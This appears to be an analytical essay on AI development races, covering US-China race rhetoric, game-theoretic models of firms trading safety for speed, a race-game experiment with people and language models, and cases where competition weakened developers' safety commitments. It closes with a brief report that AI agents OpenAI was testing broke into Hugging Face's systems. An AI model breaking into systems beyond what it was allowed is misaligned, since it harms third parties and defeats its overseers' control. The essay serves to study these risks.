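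A country has reason to accept a large risk of catastrophe to avoid coming second only if the contest is for a decisive strategic advantage. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, the contest that most resembles a race to AGI is between American companies.

### How the race story reached Washington

American fears of losing to China grew after China published its 2017 plan. That year, Altman warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to a *New Yorker* account cited by Transformer. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

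The National Security Commission on AI turned this worry into a policy program. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt led the commission, and many of its members came from the industry. Some people connected to it later took government jobs and worked on the Biden administration's export controls, which restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The administration imposed the controls in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024.

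At first, the concern was mainly about AI as a military and economic technology. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the more specific idea that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good, gained influence. Axios reporters later wrote that Biden's officials had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". In November 2024, the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke find no sign of a comparable project in China.

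The Trump administration still describes AI development as a race but defines winning differently. Its AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it measures success largely by how many people and countries use American technology. Companies supplied much of the language. OpenAI's submission to the plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every policy proposal, from data centers to copyright.

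### Did the race story cause these decisions?

A race argument probably helped cause a decision if the decision-makers gave up something they would otherwise have wanted. If they had wanted that outcome all along, the argument was more likely a justification.

Export controls on chips are the best example of the belief in a race to AGI changing policy. They cost American chipmakers sales in China, a huge market, and Nvidia called them "misguided". Concern about Chinese weapons might have led to some controls without any talk of AGI, but the officials who expanded them seem to have believed that it mattered which country built AGI first.

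Yet people who believe there is a race can disagree about which policy would win it. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China falls further behind. Sacks argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened the controls, but in November 2026 it announced new restrictions.

**State AI laws** are a better example of justification. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. One lobbyist told lawmakers that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in a race with China. Companies had good reasons to want the moratorium regardless of any race, since 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, and opponents of California's 2024 safety bill had already used the same argument. Leaders of both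 parties had warned about falling behind China, but the race argument was evidently not enough to pass the moratorium, which the Senate removed by 99 to 1.

Industry accounts of China are also hard to reconcile. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings held in 2023 and 2024, quotes an executive who warned against copying China's heavy regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that lobbyists also tell policymakers that China has little intention of regulating. Both accounts support the conclusion that America should regulate less.

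China's experience casts doubt on the claim that rules decide the race. In 2023 the government began to require tests before companies could release generative AI to the public. Some companies waited months for approval and others left the field, according to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The gap with American models still narrowed, although it had seemed likely to widen. The rules may have slowed China down, since nobody knows how fast its companies would have moved without them.

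**Energy and data centers** are a mixed case. The AI Action Plan promised faster permits for data centers, but the companies that build them would want quick permits and cheap electricity even without competition from China. Many other industries ask the government for similar help, and fear of China gives officials a reason to put AI ahead of them. The story of a race may therefore have affected how quickly AI companies got help more than what help they asked for.

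**Private spending** depends less on the race with China. Much of the $3 trillion comes from companies that compete for the same customers, and none of them could safely stop investing even if China did. Talk of the race still helps a little in raising money. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund of the same name. It reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers, so it profits if others act on his argument.

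Research money is harder to trace because frontier developers do not usually publish how they split their budgets between capabilities and safety. Military budgets give a partial view. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while companies such as Palantir and Scale AI warned Congress about China and won large contracts. China's military progress might have justified an increase even without their lobbying.

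Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, gave the clearest sign of a changed balance between speed and safety when he ordered the military to adopt AI more quickly and said it must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that this kind of reasoning lowers the standard a system has to meet, so the military may accept AI it would once have rejected as unsafe. Hegseth's statement shows how an official can use the race to defend a lower standard, but not how much money moved.

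### How talk can produce a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of having one. A real race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. Talking about a race can do harm even when nobody is racing, because it changes which policies people are willing to discuss.

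One such harm is that caution starts to look like disloyalty. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Something similar can happen in China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

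Talk of a race can also create one. Arbel and Tokson explain this through the security dilemma, a concept from international relations. One country invests in AI to protect itself, its rival sees the investment as a threat and responds, and the first country then takes the response as proof that it was right to worry.

In the earlier game between two countries, a change in expectations can make racing the better choice even if the dangers and rewards of AGI stay the same. Each country gets 5 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Suppose China thinks the United States is 50% likely to hold back. Holding back is then worth 2.5 to China on average, and racing is worth 2. If speeches in Washington lower China's estimate to 25%, holding back is worth only 1.25 and racing is worth 1.5, so China should race.

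Actions probably do more than speeches to change such estimates. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan, and China's response leads to further controls. Losing access to advanced chips would have given China reason to respond even if no American official had used the word "race".

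After nearly a decade of race talk in Washington, China's published plans still do not set a deadline for AGI or a goal of building it first. Talk of a race has therefore not been a self-fulfilling prophecy at the level of national policy. State investment in DeepSeek could be an early sign that this is changing, or it could be a government backing a successful company.

### An experiment on race messages

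In a survey of 2,000 American adults, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, included an experiment on how people respond to arguments about an arms race with China. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read nothing more or one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
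- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated how far they agreed with two proposals. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, participants weakly agreed with both. Their answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so supporting more military investment did not generally mean opposing cooperation.

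In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, only the article quoting Musk clearly changed readers' preferences, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. The article about staying ahead of China and the one with Hawking's warning had little effect. Hawking's warning mentioned catastrophic war, as the Musk article did, so the result may depend on the messenger or the exact wording.

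Race talk may still affect opinion. Even the people who read no article had already read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment compared different messages about a race and did not test the effect of mentioning one. A better test would give some people a description of the same Chinese and American investments without the words "arms race". The survey also predates ChatGPT, and it measured the views of ordinary people rather than those of the officials who write export controls.

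### What rivalry pays for

Rivalry can also raise money and attention for work worth doing anyway. The space race brought money to science that had struggled to get funding, and the National Security Commission on AI used the fear of China to ask for more public research. Even the AI Action Plan calls for investment in making AI systems easier to understand and control. A politician who would ignore a request for safety research might approve the same research if it were presented as a way to keep American AI ahead.

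Competition has also helped users directly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke credit strong open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI with pushing OpenAI and other American companies to reconsider their policies on open release. Chip shortages pushed Chinese developers to make their models cheaper to run. These benefits came from ordinary competition for users and didn't require either country to believe that the first to reach AGI would win everything.

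Money spent on a race tends to go to whatever the public counts as being ahead. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that governments often judge their progress by international rankings of AI "readiness", some of which use weak proxies for it. One gives equal weight to having a national AI strategy and to the share of people who use the internet. If a ranking counted successful safety tests, competing governments might fund more of them. Arbel and Tokson propose something similar. They argue that the United States should compete to build the most useful and reliable AI, and weigh the costs and benefits of regulating it as it does for medicines and cars.

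## Why would a race make developers take more risk?

A developer that skips a safety test may finish sooner, and if it wins the race, it keeps most of the prize. If the untested system then causes a disaster, the developer bears only part of the harm, because everyone suffers, including competitors that ran every test.

Suppose two companies are competing for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 200 in a disaster. Skipping a test raises a company's chance of winning from 50% to 60% and the chance of disaster by two percentage points. On average, the company gains 10 from the better odds and loses 4 from the added danger, so it skips the test. Its rival does the same for the same reason. Their odds return to 50%, the chance of disaster is now four points higher, and each company is worse off by 8. A company with no rivals would have run the test, because skipping it would have added danger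 without improving its odds.

Developers face the same trap as countries in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can choose how much safety to give up and watch what their rivals do.

### How a close rival reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it dislikes losing. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

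Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e) × s on average. It therefore holds back as long as:

(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can be this safe without losing its place. Since safety can't exceed 1, it chooses:

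s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If e is 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The second team never overtakes, but the leader gives up most of its safety to make overtaking unattractive.

Teams are safer when losing matters less to them, and sharing the prize is one way to make it matter less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose e is 1, the lead is 0.2 and the winner gives away half. If all the teams value the donations as much as winning, e effectively falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops from 80% to 60%. If the winner gives away 80%, the leader no longer needs to take any risk. The benefit is smaller if the teams dislike the causes, and it disappears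 if they expect the winner to break its promise.

### When knowing more makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can take more risk when they know more about the race. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams in two cases. In the first, the teams hate losing and differ widely in capability, so skill affects who wins more than cutting safety does. In the second, they mind losing less but are closer in capability.

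| What each team knows | Wide differences (e = 1, capabilities from 0 to 2) | Small differences (e = 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position gains little on average from cutting safety slightly, because it may already be far ahead or far behind. If it learns that a rival is close, the same cut may decide the race. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. Such teams seldom win when capability matters a lot, so it is then more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. The opposite can be true when capability matters little.

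This seems to contradict Sarah Kreps's argument that the greatest danger is not knowing how close rivals are to AGI. But Kreps was worried about countries starting wars out of fear, while the model covers only how much safety developers give up. The model also lets each team choose only once, so a team can't respond when it learns that a rival has shown restraint.

### More competitors

When teams know each other's capabilities, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are usually closer in capability. If e is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

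*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. With enough firms, they race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026), Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt the firm anyway, as in Tan's model. This could explain why company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation but keep building it. Another possible explanation is that leaders mean their warnings but believe their own company will be more careful than its rivals.

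More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work. Above the critical number of firms, they make it less safe. Limiting every developer's computing power could therefore reduce safety if there are only two or three developers.

### Firms that can see each other stop

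Developers watch their competitors for years and can change course. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this situation with two firms that advance at the same speed until one or both decide to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development could cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, but once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

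If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where:

hazard rate = proportional gain in profits from going further while the rival stands still

For example, if another week of development would raise all future profits by 1% but carries a 1% chance of losing them, a firm has nothing to gain by continuing. A firm that stops at this point knows its rival will notice and stop too, so neither needs to continue out of fear that the other will.

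Even so, the race may end very late. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with time measured in years, better technology raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30% a year by enlarging the market and another 50% by taking customers from an equally advanced rival. The hazard rate starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. If market shares were fixed, the firms would stop after one year, when the hazard rate reached 30% and the total chance of disaster was 22%. Competition for customers can keep them going for three and a half years, until the hazard rate reaches 80% and the total chance of disaster is 78%.

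### Slow news and low trust

A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the rival takes long enough to notice, both firms racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only its own plan. But in another of the paper's examples, where disaster comes after an average of one year of racing, that equilibrium requires an average delay of more than 15 years. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, though each waits a little in the hope of stopping second.

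Mistrust can do more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that the other will never stop, whatever the danger. If news takes two years on average in the same example, there are three possibilities:

- If a firm gives its rival less than about a 9% chance of being willing to stop, neither ever stops and disaster is certain.
- Between 9% and 17%, two reasonable firms may stop together or race until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do.
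- Above 17%, stopping first can be worthwhile. If each gives the other a 50% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that two reasonable firms race forever is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because the firms' future profits are worth more than eight times as much if both stop as they are if both race. If the danger were smaller, the firms would need more trust.

Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped does not always make firms more likely to stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, both may stop without waiting for proof that the other has, because waiting is too dangerous. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither does. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the news takes less than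 about seven months. Monitoring that shortens the delay, but not enough, could therefore undo a fragile agreement that better monitoring would support.

The results also depend on the assumption that the danger ends when development ends. If existing systems remain dangerous, a firm weighs the extra profits from continuing only against the added danger, because it faces the existing danger either way. A severe but constant risk then gives it no reason to stop. Higher background risk can even prolong the race, since firms that expect to lose everything soon have less to protect.

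### Slowing down without stopping

In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and a larger gap is at least as dangerous as a smaller one. Firms can avoid all risk by advancing only as fast as safety research, the pace Amodei has called for.

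Whether developers race depends on the level of danger. When it is low, they race. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what developers expect each other to do. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, even without a government to enforce restraint.

Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they advanced at top speed, but safety research could keep up with only half that speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research would mean giving up half of this growth, so both firms would be better off pacing if racing carried a hazard of more than 10% a year. If safety research could keep up with 80% of top speed, the threshold would fall to 4%. Faster safety research therefore means that firms lose less growth by pacing, and it also reduces danger directly. For pacing to last, each firm must also prefer pacing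 together to pulling ahead alone. For some levels of danger, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

A yearly risk low enough for firms to race can still add up to a large one. At 3% a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is 26%, and it keeps rising as long as the race continues. The model also assumes that the firms agree on the danger. If one believes the risk is 1% a year and the other 20%, the first may race even if both would have paced themselves had they agreed on 20%.

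Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies usually have better systems internally than those they have released. In the model, the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, so breaking away is more tempting. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues. Information helps firms cooperate when they can act on it in time, but the teams in their paper learn that a rival is close and cannot respond to its restraint.

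In Tan's model, the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not deter racing, because the rival will deploy its system anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can influence each other. A greater danger is therefore more likely to restrain companies that can monitor one another than countries that expect their rivals to race in secret.

### How much faster is a race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a race speeds up the last stage of development, from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, spend 5% on safety, and use the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe ruins all three, but finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

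Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for every company, chosen to maximize their combined payoff. Each of the other cases in the table removes one cause of the race.

| | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the last stage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company bears all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
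| Finishing early does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research. Development still finishes because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. If the rule could delay the finish by only 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

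On average, the contest for the prize accounts for more of the danger than the shared hazard does, but which matters more depends on the order in which Gan removes them. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. Removing the contest second, when companies already bear all the danger they add, closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%, which leaves 35% for the shared hazard. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. Each company counts only a third of the danger it adds, which triples the influence of every reason to hurry, including the prize, on its decision.

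### Where Gan's result comes from

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them from data. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capabilities, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The model therefore shows how a race of this speed could arise, but does not predict that one will.

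The large benefit of delay depends heavily on how quickly safety research reduces danger. In the model, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by 64%, compared with 10% in the main examples based on Bostrom's timing model. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule would not call for it.

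If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still cuts it to about 4%, but the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%, which is less than the shared hazard's share. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, makes companies choose the assumed research share, because impatience and the shared hazard alone push them beyond it. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the risk from AI. These estimates are not directly comparable with Gan's figure, which assumes development at full speed, but someone who accepts them should not rely on this breakdown of causes.

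The calculation also fails if the last stage takes less than about 13 months at full speed. Slowing down still reduces the danger, but the benefit of slowing down no longer rises steadily with speed. If the stage takes nine months, for example, a month of delay helps most when companies use about 16% of their computing power for research, and less when they use more. A company whose rivals use half of theirs would then do better by nearly stopping or by racing even harder. If Gan instead keeps the strength of the contest fixed, companies use as much computing power as they can for capabilities, and the risk is still far lower at the pace set by a common rule.

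Within these limits, partial measures achieve little. If only one company adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm's credible promise to be careful can slow its rivals. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they may even speed up slightly if it is small compared with what the companies keep anyway.

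Requiring more safety work has a similar weakness. If every company spends 25% of its computing power on safety, the race becomes less dangerous, but companies respond by raising the share they spend on research to 75%. The risk falls to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits speed. Gan therefore does not expect the September 2026 White House accord, which covers safety audits but not speed, to slow the race.

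### Fully open research

Instead of following a common rule on speed, every company could publish its capability findings immediately. In Gan's model, this slows the race to the same pace as the rule would. No company can get ahead, because each discovery helps them all equally. Each company also bears all the danger from its research, since any advance it makes moves everyone forward.

The result holds only if developers publish all their research immediately. A developer that waits a few months to publish a discovery has a lead for those months, and any research kept private restores part of the race. Foreign rivals could also read the findings without publishing their own. DeepSeek's open models fall well short of full publication because a company can release a finished model without sharing its current research.

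In Gan's model, the catastrophe is a loss of control over AI. This leaves out the danger that criminals or terrorists might use what companies publish. Gan also assumes that one company still wins a valuable prize by chance. If identical technology instead drove prices down, there might be no prize, and investors would have less reason to fund the research. That could slow development further, but companies would then be unlikely to agree to publish everything.

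### People and language models in a race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested people in a two-player race game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, including both of them, then gave the same game to language models. In each round, both players secretly choose safe development, which moves them forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. They also earn points:

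| Player's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The game lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it has a 20% chance of ending, so the average length is nine rounds. The player further ahead wins 100 points, or the players split them if tied. The winner may then lose everything. The chance of this is the fraction of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

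The rules give players a strong reason to be slightly less safe than their rival. If both are always safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 points. A player who is unsafe just once wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of losing it is only 10%, so the player can expect about 99 points. But if the rival responds by being unsafe too, both may take many more risks.

In a theoretical version of the game, where successful strategies spread through a population, the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10% was to always play unsafe. At 60%, it was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, it was to start safe and then copy. But people who played the game behaved about the same at 60% and 90%. Their later choices were more closely related to the rival's last move, whether they were ahead or behind, and how they had started. These relationships come from Domingos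 and Han's exploratory analysis and need further testing.

The seven language models had no common strategy. Models that were unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to danger, a rival's move or falling behind. Adding a third, fourth or fifth player did not consistently make the models more or less safe.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the game, using 41 short questions about its rules, scores and current state. Models often recalled the rules but could still lose track of the race or miscalculate their expected points. Giving them the correct arithmetic or changing the labels for their answers could change their choices, even though the game was the same. The choices are therefore poor evidence of what AI agents would do if they helped run a real developer.

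In both experiments, only the winner could suffer a disaster, so neither tested a shared one. A losing player kept all the points earned during the game, however reckless either player had been. The experiments show how people and models respond to competition when the risks they take fall mostly on themselves. A test of the main argument about AGI would need a disaster that makes both players lose everything.

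### What the models leave out

**Liability** could make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Tan calculates that in a two-player race, a penalty of twice the harm a catastrophe would do to one player would remove the incentive to deploy AI at an expected loss. But no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and no court could collect after human extinction. Tan replies that liability for smaller accidents could still help, because a developer cannot tell in advance whether a flaw will cause a small accident or a catastrophe. Fear of the smaller penalty may therefore lead it to fix both kinds of flaw.

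**Customers** may refuse to buy unsafe products. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses the same points for each round as the experiments above but adds a chance that customers discover unsafe work and reject the product. Against a safe rival, unsafe work then earns less per round than safe work if customers discover it more than 58% of the time. The risk of rejection deters unsafe work best in a long race, where developers depend on regular sales. Lost sales hardly matter when a huge final prize is close. In the paper's short race, when unsafe work carries a 33% to 78% chance of disaster, developers tend to choose it even though they would be better off as a group if they all worked safely.

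Safety researchers may need capable models to study. Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models leave this out, and in Gan's main calculation, a month of safety research is equally useful whether AI is weak or strong. If Bostrom is right that safety research will speed up once AGI exists, slowing down early helps less than these models suggest, and slowing down later helps more. Racing gives researchers capable models sooner but leaves little time to study them. In Gan's 18-month race, the companies take about three months to cross the second half of the capability scale, where three-quarters of the danger lies.

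## Has competition weakened safety work in practice?

If the formal models are right, developers with close rivals should do less safety work than they would without them. Nobody can test this directly, because every frontier developer has rivals. Comparing one company at two dates helps a little, but its models, budget and safety methods will have changed along with its competition. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a company weakened a safety commitment and gave competition as the reason.

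### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, a change one tester called "reckless". Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with later models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and that the tests had also become less thorough.

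The timing fits the prediction, since no competitor had a model as good as GPT-4 while OpenAI was testing it, but Google and Anthropic had caught up by 2025. But OpenAI was also releasing models far more often, and many were modest improvements on ones its staff had already tested. A week may be enough to test a small update, especially if software runs tests that people used to run by hand. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published days after the newspaper's report, refers to such "scalable evaluations". Still, at least one tester thought there was too little time.

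Anthropic's experience shows that a strict timetable can also harm testing. Its first safety policy required tests every three months. In 2024, it finished one round three days late and said the delay had improved the results. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of such changes). A longer interval leaves more time for each round, but models can also improve more between rounds.

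Safety tests can fall behind models' capabilities even if nobody hurries. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

### Staff and computing power for safety

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team.

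Competition may explain the broken pledge, since chips that safety researchers are using can't train or run a product at the same time. But OpenAI was struggling to meet demand for ChatGPT, and even without rivals it would have had to choose between using its chips to serve customers and using them for safety research.

OpenAI reorganized its safety staff again in 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. The next month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI disputes the report and says the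 team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Merging safety and research could give safety staff more influence over how researchers train models, but it could also leave them reporting to someone whose deadlines they may need to delay.

Spending on one kind of safety work has risen. OpenAI now requires constant monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That is a large increase in a close race, and OpenAI accepted it only after its agents had attacked another company.

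### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a "system card" or "model card" with a new model, describing its tests and known dangers. Several were late or missing in 2025:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. It described the first release as experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
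- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

All three companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how they managed severe risks. A late report prevents outsiders from checking test results before people start using the model, though it doesn't mean the company skipped the tests. These cases may be a poor guide to later releases, because since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety information with new frontier models.

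### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The April 2025 version introduced a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. Before doing so, it has to meet four conditions:

- confirm that the risks have really changed
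- announce the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. The third condition may be easy to meet, because once one dangerous system is available, a second may add little to the total risk. If several developers reasoned this way in turn, each could lower its standards a little without breaking its own rules.

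Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in the same update. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred to the April 2025 version when it rated Astra as the company's first model with a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks.

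Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required the company to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic (2026) dropped this commitment in a new version released in February. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

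Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the clearest evidence that competition has weakened a safety promise, since Anthropic named competition as a cause. The revision changed future commitments, however. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and that it began publishing assessments of the overall risk from its models.

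People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, notes that earlier versions of the policy allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Many outsiders still believe Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If the company could always withdraw these commitments, they offered less protection than many readers had assumed.

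The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. It explains that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet, so it gave up the commitment before any pause had cost it its position. What it now promises depends on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
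|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| Every close rival can make such a case | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival is careless | No specific promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider a pause |

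The last row describes the situation in which a promise to delay would matter most. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer takes the greatest risks when a rival is close behind.

The two promises to delay also apply only to very advanced models, such as ones that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

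### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, jointly investigated the agents' behavior.

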